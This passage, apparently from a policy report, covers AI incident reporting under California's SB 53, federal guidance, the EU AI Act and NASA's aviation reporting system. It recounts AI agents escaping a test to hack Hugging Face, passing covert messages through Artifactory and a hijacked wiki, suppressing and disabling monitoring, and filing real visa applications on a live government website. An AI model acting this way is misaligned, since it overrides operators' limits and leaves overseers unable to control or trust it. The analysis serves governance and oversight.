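The threshold was a political choice. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, told Pho that this was a mistake. A higher threshold spares a small office from sorting through many trivial reports. But regulators can learn very little about how to prevent deaths or a billion dollars of damage if they receive reports only after such harm has occurred.

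### What California's lawsuit can reach

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. SB 53 leaves such laws in force, so a developer can still be sued over an event that it need not report.

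Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack.

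Whether OpenAI has to report an event depends on how serious the event was. The lawsuit is about whether OpenAI behaved reasonably and told the truth, so the missed warnings that METR and Redwood's agreement kept them from assessing are also relevant. The state can also ask the court to order OpenAI to produce documents and testimony, as the news publishers did.

Such documents might settle when OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, however, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the date of discovery, so a developer's own account of when it found out can decide whether it reported on time.

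The complaint makes its allegations "based on information and belief", so the state still has to prove them. It also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone notes that Bonta cites an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This behavior seems much closer to SB 53's fourth category than the attack on Hugging Face does. The public cannot use a records request to learn whether OpenAI reported it to Cal OES.

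The use of OpenAI's publications is fair, but other developers will notice it. SB 53 does not prevent the Attorney General from using an incident report against the company that filed it. The Attorney General may also pass reports to other agencies, sue for failure to report, and sue over the incident itself. These powers make the Attorney General hard for developers to capture, but they also give developers' lawyers a good reason to disclose little in the "short and plain statement" of the incident.

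### Similar laws in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups them with California because all three states' laws combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Her office also announced a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

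Several state custodians could check one another, in the polycentric way that Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues described. If Cal OES received a report and New York did not, the two offices could compare their records and ask why. SB 53 permits Cal OES to share reports with the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but does not expressly mention its counterparts in other states. Without sharing, three offices would each hold a short account by the same author. The extra copies would protect against one office losing its own, but would do little to show whether the account was true.

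### Federal guidance on control incidents and near misses

No general federal law requires developers to report AI incidents. Even the reporting rule for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which Congress ordered in 2022, was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) meanwhile expanded its existing form to cover attackers' techniques in more detail.

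*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on their task or measures that preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

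"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an attacker's hidden instruction makes an agent leak files, the leak is primarily a cybersecurity incident. The two categories can overlap, because a control incident is defined by its source, the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative causes both.

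A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This definition lets agencies learn from failures that harmed no one. It also avoids having to decide, as in California, how close an event came to killing 50 people.

Applying the definitions to particular events shows how much wider they are than California's. None of the following would clearly require a report under SB 53:

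| Event | Federal category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Control incident and cybersecurity incident | No one directed them to leave the test |
| Agents pass messages through Artifactory in June | Near miss or control incident | They bypassed their isolation, but someone might dispute whether this was "significant" |
| An Anthropic model files visa applications on a live government website | Control incident | It was supposed to use a practice form |
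| A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant leak files | Cybersecurity incident | An attacker directed the action |
| A spy copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Cybersecurity incident | A person, not the model, crossed the boundary |

Hoefer reports that when a practice visa form failed to load, an AI model found the real form on a State Department site and used it to file 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic voluntarily reported the episode to the government.

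About two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders traced the June alert in the table's second row to agents passing messages. If OpenAI had notified an agency then, someone outside the company might have asked why the test was still running. But the guidance did not exist at the time, and even now a developer could decline to follow it.

Some of the practices seem to respond to that attack. Under these, developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels, use each piece of computing infrastructure only once where possible, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. Developers should also create a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents to them. Hugging Face could have used such a channel if it had known whose agents were attacking it.

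The guidance's recommendations on evidence go well beyond California's four-item report. As Hoefer summarises it, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and look for root causes. They should also write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before letting agents resume work. Separate practices cover securing the monitors, notifying the government, informing affected parties and sharing information publicly. A developer that followed all this would have a far better record for an investigator to read, but would still have custody of it.

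The rules for that record appear to be unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

### A reporting process under a defence official

The White House has made firmer demands. In October, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents with their models immediately and repair any damage quickly. It then assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design the reporting process. Hoefer writes that the process will cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). This is broader than the guidance on control incidents.

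A defence official has some advantages as a custodian, because the Pentagon has secure systems for handling secrets, staff who understand cyberattacks, and enough authority to reach a chief executive directly. Few state offices could offer all three. Immediate disclosure would also help if an escaped agent were still active, because waiting 15 days would be far too long.

However, Michael's department develops and buys AI for the armed forces. It might hesitate to publicise a dangerous fault in a model it depends on, or might favour a supplier it needs. In either case, the department would be captured by its own interests as much as by the industry. California could not easily fill the gap, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

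The NSA has a related conflict because it describes its work as both signals intelligence, or intercepting foreign communications, and cybersecurity (NSA, 2026). Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The NSA's cybersecurity staff would want the manufacturer to fix the flaw at once, but its intelligence staff might want to use it first. A developer that reported the incident to the NSA would inform both groups. CISA and NIST, which have no spying mission, would be safer first recipients if they controlled what they passed on.

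Reports could also expose users, because a faithful account of an incident in a deployed product may include the conversation that led up to it. A developer could remove names before sending the report, but a user who is the only vet on her island would still be recognisable. Limits on what agencies may keep and how they may use it would matter more for her than the security of the agencies' computers.

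SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's own. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, even if it doesn't require a report to California. If Cal OES designated the Force's process, custody of the reports could move from California to the federal government, although California could still penalise a developer for breaking the federal standard.

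### Auditors chosen and paid by the companies

The administration turned to private auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to set up internal safety teams, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

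An auditor can compare a company's account with its logs, which Cal OES cannot do with a four-item report. Auditors may also notice incidents that the company overlooked. The federal key practices likewise recommend working with independent external auditors.

But each company hires its own auditor and, unlike the farmers who paid Valencia's ditch-riders, may be better off if that auditor overlooks an incident. An auditor who writes a damaging report risks losing the next contract, and one who misses a problem may never be found out. The three researchers at OpenAI worried about future access even though they took no payment, and an auditor with a large contract would have more to lose.

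A public body could choose the auditors and charge the companies for them, which would weaken this incentive without costing taxpayers much. It would also help to require auditors to send serious findings to a regulator as well as to the company. Otherwise the findings would stay confidential, and outsiders would learn only that an audit had taken place.

### Candour, subpoenas and safe harbours

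One part of the federal government was asking companies to be open about incidents while another was investigating them. CBS News wrote in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Subpoenas can uncover what voluntary reports leave out, but they can also lead employees to discuss faults by phone and leave written records to lawyers.

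A useful report explains what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Confidentiality removes only part of the risk of reporting, because a report that journalists cannot read may still reach an agency that can sue.

Suppose an incident would cost the developer *L* in lawsuits and lost business if it became public, and the fine for hiding it is *f*. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders discover a hidden incident, and *u* the chance that an honest report is used against the developer. On money alone, reporting is worthwhile when *uL* is less than *p*(*L* + *f*).

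If *L* is $20 million, *f* is California's maximum of $1 million and *p* is 5%, hiding the incident costs $1.05 million on average, and the developer should report only if *u* is below 5.25%. Doubling the fine raises that limit to 5.5%, while raising the chance of discovery to 50% raises it to 52.5%. The figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, but with a fine this small, better detection and better protection for reporters each encourage reporting much more than a somewhat larger penalty does.

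Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the think tank GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes proposals of both kinds. Kara observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that the firms' agents had breached. He recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. He also proposes requiring developers to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up checks and lessons shared with the rest of the industry.

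His proposal to specify what data developers must preserve seems the easiest to justify, because every later investigation depends on that data and preserving it does not require anyone to hand over a trade secret. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators lacked the times of individual actions and did not see the messages from an earlier board. A rule could require developers to keep timestamps, complete transcripts and copies of any system they replace. It would need to state clearly what triggers this duty and when it ends, or it would become another order to save everyone's conversations indefinitely.

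Kara calls for more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions, which would address a different gap. Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had broken in. If victims could identify the developer, *p* would rise without on-site inspections.

Kara would require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, so investigators' access would no longer depend on an invitation. Investigations are expensive and skilled investigators are scarce, so the threshold for an investigation would have to be well above the threshold for a simple report. The brief's case is strong for an event like the Hugging Face attack, where the voluntary inquiry produced useful findings but did not cover how training had contributed.

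Safe harbours are more contentious. Kara suggests a trial of legal protections that encourage companies to report early and candidly, much like those American aviation gives pilots who report their own mistakes. In the calculation above, this reduces *u*. But a careless company could abuse the protection by reporting a disaster at once and then claiming immunity. A narrower version could bar agencies from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could also exclude false statements and reckless conduct, and lapse if the developer failed to preserve the evidence. A trial is sensible because nobody yet knows how many more reports AI companies would make with such protection.

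Separating learning from enforcement might also help. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from formal notification of an authority. Companies could report near misses to a body that only studies such events, and be required to report serious incidents to an enforcement agency. That body would need firm rules on when it could pass a report on, since a promise of confidentiality offers little protection if the FTC can subpoena the body.

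### How much California can verify

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach behind SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may be ineffective, but that waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims. The report also argues that even an imperfect law of this kind will produce evidence for better ones.

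This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but SB 53's incident rules rely much more on trust than on verification. Cal OES can review a report, but the law gives it no power to enter a developer's offices, search its logs or question its engineers. The lawsuit against OpenAI may provide some of this access, but it also makes the two sides opponents. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

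The law's best internal check on developers is its protection of whistleblowers. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them, and a large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who saw OpenAI's June alert might have had grounds to speak up even though the company had no duty to report. But the engineer would have needed to recognise the danger, and the staff on call that day did not think the test had to stop.

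Finding people qualified to verify the reports may be harder than giving them legal powers. The Carnegie report discloses that one member of its writing group, Michael Chen, has since moved to Cal OES and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is now at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they show how small the field is, and that a state official may be reviewing incident reports from former colleagues. The waiting periods proposed in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* would reduce that risk, but they would also make it harder for the state to hire people who can interpret transcripts.

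SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing it is up to the Legislature. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to toughen it. OpenAI has already had to explain its worst known incident in public, so it would lose little if its competitors had to report theirs.

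## Incident reports and log-keeping under the EU AI Act

According to GovAI, the attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which has taken effect in stages since 2024, divides custody by type of record and level of government. Companies keep the logs. National authorities receive incident reports about high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or emergency calls. Reports about the most capable general-purpose models go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

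### Logs that stay with companies

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on privacy, can change the period. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator may be able to study a system's design long after the logs are gone.

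These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

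The Act has no equivalent of Article 12 for general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. Developers must therefore document an incident once they recognise it, but the Act sets no minimum period for keeping the everyday logs in which someone might first notice it, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in June.

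### Two routes for incident reports

Article 3(49), as DLA Piper (2025) sets it out, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

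A hiring system that illegally screened out older applicants could qualify as a reportable incident, even though nobody would be physically hurt. Near misses do not count. DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of the relevant terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticized.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products already on sale. It starts to apply on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the other high-risk rules start later, so it is unclear how much Article 73 can require before December 2027.

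Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the Act does not say how many days that means. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the numbers. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

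| Event | Article 73: report to national authority | Code of Practice: report to AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the deadlines for a first report, which may be incomplete. Under the Code, the developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the documentation for at least five years. The report should describe the chain of events, the model involved, the outputs that contributed and the root cause, as far as the developer knows them. California requires much less, and covers stolen weights only if someone is hurt as a result.

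A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal points out. This is weaker protection than the safe harbours Kara proposed, because the Commission both receives the report and can fine the company that sent it.

### A mishandled emergency call

Suppose that in March 2028 a man having a stroke calls for an ambulance. The city's software ranks his call too low, help arrives late, and he is left with permanent brain damage. A small company made the software, which runs on a large developer's general-purpose model.

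The next day, the ambulance service realises that the ranking may be to blame. Article 26(5) requires it to tell the software company first and then the national authority. The software company must report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Before informing the authority, the company may not alter the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find later. The authority must immediately notify the Commission.

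The model's developer may also have to report to the AI Office, but its deadline under the Code starts when it learns that its model was involved. The developer may not learn this unless the software company tells it.

| Holder | Day 1 | Day 15 | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance service | Recording of the call and its own logs | The same | May delete the logs unless another law forbids it |
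| Software company | Logs from its system | Logs and findings from its own investigation | May delete the logs but not the technical documentation |
| Model developer | Prompts and replies, if its contract lets it keep them | The same, plus an incident file if it knows | The incident file, but perhaps not the prompts |
| National authority | A notice from the ambulance service | The software company's report | The report and any logs it demanded |
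| AI Office | Nothing | The authority's notice and perhaps the developer's report | Both, plus anything it requested |

The developer's copy is the most easily lost. If the developer deletes prompts after 30 days, as OpenAI does by default, its copy could be gone five months before the software company may delete its own logs. Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer would have no copy. The authority can demand the software company's logs under Article 21. If it needs information about the model, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75 to get this from the developer, but it would have to act within the first month to be sure that the prompts still existed.

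A single stroke is also easy to notice. If the software had ranked callers with a regional accent too low for a year, someone would have to compare thousands of calls to find out, and by then the companies could lawfully have deleted the first half of the logs.

### What the Commission can demand

Until August 2026 the AI Office had to rely on persuasion. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reports. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover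 or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined for misleading answers alone. The AI Office will still try talks first and use its formal powers where those prove insufficient, according to its guidance relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for an evaluation, up to any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, after considering their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but does not choose one. OpenAI itself chose the researchers from METR and Redwood, and gave them far less access than the Commission can request.

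Under one clause, the Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do with the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable, because a developer that could read the test questions could train its next model on them. But switching off the logs also removes the best independent record of the evaluators' conduct. If a copy of the weights later turned up for sale, the developer would struggle to show whether an evaluator had taken it. Encrypting the access log and leaving the key with a court would have protected both sides.

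Under Article 78, officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. This limits the damage from a leak, but the Commission's copy may be gone by the time a later investigator looks for it.

A developer facing a fine can see the evidence after the Commission sends its preliminary findings. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted but may not pass it on. The company itself receives versions redacted to protect other people's secrets. The regulation gives the victim of an incident no similar right, so Hugging Face could supply evidence for a case against OpenAI and never see OpenAI's reply.

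### The scientific panel's alerts

The Act also provides for a panel of scientists who can press the AI Office to act. Its 60 members serve renewable terms of 24 months, and most work in universities, according to the European Commission. Their declarations of interest are public. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 take part. A third of the members, or 20, can authorise a request to a developer for information, but the request must go through the Commission.

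After an alert, the Commission may demand documents, evaluate the model or order changes, but it does not have to. Before using these powers, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states have seats. If the AI Office ignored a dangerous model, 60 experts and probably 27 governments would therefore know.

That is a useful check on inaction but a weak check on anything else. The panel cannot open the AI Office's files itself, so it would have trouble noticing if officials lost or misused a report. Its members have also signed confidentiality declarations, which could make it risky for them to tell the public about an alert the Commission had shelved. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026, after the press had been covering them for months.

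### OpenAI's reports and the Commission's questions

OpenAI had been required to report serious incidents since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce the requirement. OpenAI traced the attack to Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, so the Code's five-day limit for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have expired around 25 July. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that by 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

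The Commission's first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients. According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent each company a request. In November the Commission asked for more information. Its questions, listed in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

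Asking how many incidents there were implies that the reports had not settled the number. Two other cases show why. OpenAI filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to pass messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said such reports are "not just a tick-box" but would not say when this one arrived. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay. OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv asked about it for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.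 *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

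The AI Office has few people to assess the material it receives. Its enforcement unit had 36 staff when it gained its powers, according to The Next Web, and Pisonero Hernández reported earlier for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on safety. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, puts the number of companies that received the first requests at more than 30. If that is right, the unit has about one person per company. By comparison, three visitors spent six days on one week of OpenAI's transcripts.

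### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

OpenAI's notification does not prove that the law required one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The opposing argument starts from Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* applies this exemption to the attack because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal.

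Huxiu finds the same gap in the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, and a provider is someone who places a model on the market. A developer that never releases a model could therefore argue that it isn't that model's provider.

Two facts weaken this defence for the July attack. About one in 20 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to the public, so cep's description fits most of the agents but not all. The attack also reached live systems, and Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear whether an escape turns a contained test into a real-world one. OpenAI did not intend to test anything on Hugging Face, but its loss of control over the experiment leaves it with a poor claim to the exemption.

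It is also debatable whether the agents' theft of login credentials and four code repositories was severe enough to count as "serious harm to property". The Code's separate category for cybersecurity breaches makes a report easier to justify, but the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the law.

OpenAI probably did have to report, mainly because Sol took part. If every agent had run on the research model, the company would have had a reasonable argument for not reporting the same damage to the same victim. This is a poor distinction because developers often test their most capable models for months before release, when they know least about them. The exemption may also limit the Commission's power to evaluate models. The Commission could demand access to Sol, but OpenAI could reply that the encrypted research model behind most of the attack is not a general-purpose model under the Act.

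The Commission seems to be considering another route. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers dispute that too. Legislators could settle the question by ending the exemption as soon as a model under test affects anyone outside the company, which would keep ordinary research exempt.

### A hierarchy with local branches

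The Act sets up a hierarchy with national authorities below the Commission, although it looks polycentric on paper. National authorities have their own powers to request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that separate authorities may check high-risk systems in areas such as finance and law enforcement. For frontier models, however, Article 88 gives enforcement power to the Commission alone. National authorities send the Commission their incident reports and depend on it for information about the underlying models. The Commission also drafts the reporting templates and decides what to do with the panel's alerts. The main body above it is the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or change a fine but cannot make officials examine logs.

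With a single enforcer, OpenAI cannot choose a lenient country, and capture by industry is less likely than in a small state that depends on one large employer. The more obvious danger is political pressure. In July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law, The Next Web reports. If the Commission went easy on an American developer to protect European car exports, no national authority could take up the case. The AI Office, which enforces the rules, also works on the Commission's goal of getting Europe to adopt AI quickly.

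The gaps are mostly where one custodian's duties end before another's begin: unreleased models, near misses, and prompts that a developer deletes before anyone links them to a harm. Countries also differ in how ready they are to enforce the Act. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that enforcement will depend on member states giving their authorities enough resources. GovAI points out that EU law does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to share the lessons routinely, so a second ambulance service using the same model might hear nothing about the first one's stroke patient.

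Duplicate reports are less of a problem than they appear, because regulators can compare them. The stroke case could produce one report from the software company and another from the model's developer, and a leak of patient data would add a third under privacy law. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 deals with such overlaps, as Latham & Watkins explain, and the Digital Omnibus is meant to reduce overlapping supervision. A single form would save everyone time, but the software company and the developer have different reasons to shift the blame, so comparing their separate reports could expose an omission that neither would admit. An open letter that Uuk summarises calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves. The EU could begin by comparing the reports it already receives, which would take little extra work.

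## Incident reports held by third parties, from aviation to AI

California's Attorney General and the European Commission can both use an incident report against the company that sent it. In 1975, American pilots were similarly supposed to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. That arrangement failed, and NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has run for 50 years. AI has no equivalent, though several organisations collect some of the same kinds of information.

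### Why pilots would not report to their regulator

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. The plane descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *ASRS*, there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces American aviation rules. The FAA reportedly replied that it didn't know what to do with the information.

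The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but after six months it had received no reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces part of the distrust of the FAA to its earlier study of near midair collisions. Pilots and others who had supplied information for the study came to believe that the FAA had kept the results from them and had manipulated or omitted data. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself, and suggested NASA.

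NASA's scientists were already studying human error in aviation and wanted the data. The FAA agreed to pay for the system. Aviation organisations asked NASA to remove airline names and aircraft models from the database, then encouraged their members to take part. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 and was soon receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, when its designers had expected 2,000. The change of custodian was only one reason, alongside the organisations' support and the promise of protection from penalties, but the union had made its support conditional on that change.

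### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads a faded marking at night and taxis onto a runway where another aircraft is about to land. The other crew sees her and climbs away. She describes the event on an ASRS form, which has a detachable strip for her name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what follows:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If it reveals a hazard, they can send an alert, without her name, to someone able to fix it.
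2. They combine her report with any others about the same event and choose which events to analyse in detail.
3. An analyst may telephone her to ask what she saw or why she turned.
4. NASA removes anything that could identify her and returns the strip, stamped with the date, as her receipt.
5. After a final check, the anonymous record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA can telephone reporters to learn things that a form would miss. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

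Once NASA returns the strip, the pilot has the only proof that she filed a report. In the early years, the FAA could ask NASA whether it had a report about a particular incident, but now the pilot decides whether to produce the strip. After NASA deletes her details, no court or future government can obtain them from it, though an order like the one that stopped OpenAI's deletions could prevent NASA from deleting the details in later reports. Deletion also means that nobody can check the published record against the original or ask the pilot another question years later.

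NASA can't repair runways, so it alerts those who can. In 2023 it alerted Los Angeles airport to confusing taxiway markings, and the airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. It says the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now generally receives over 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846. More than half of those came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and only 266 from air traffic controllers.

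### How far the protection goes

In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises that it will not seek reports filed with NASA and that NASA will not release them to the FAA. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. NASA leaves the reporter's name on such reports and sends those about crimes to the Justice Department and those about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies to the FAA. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality in running the system.

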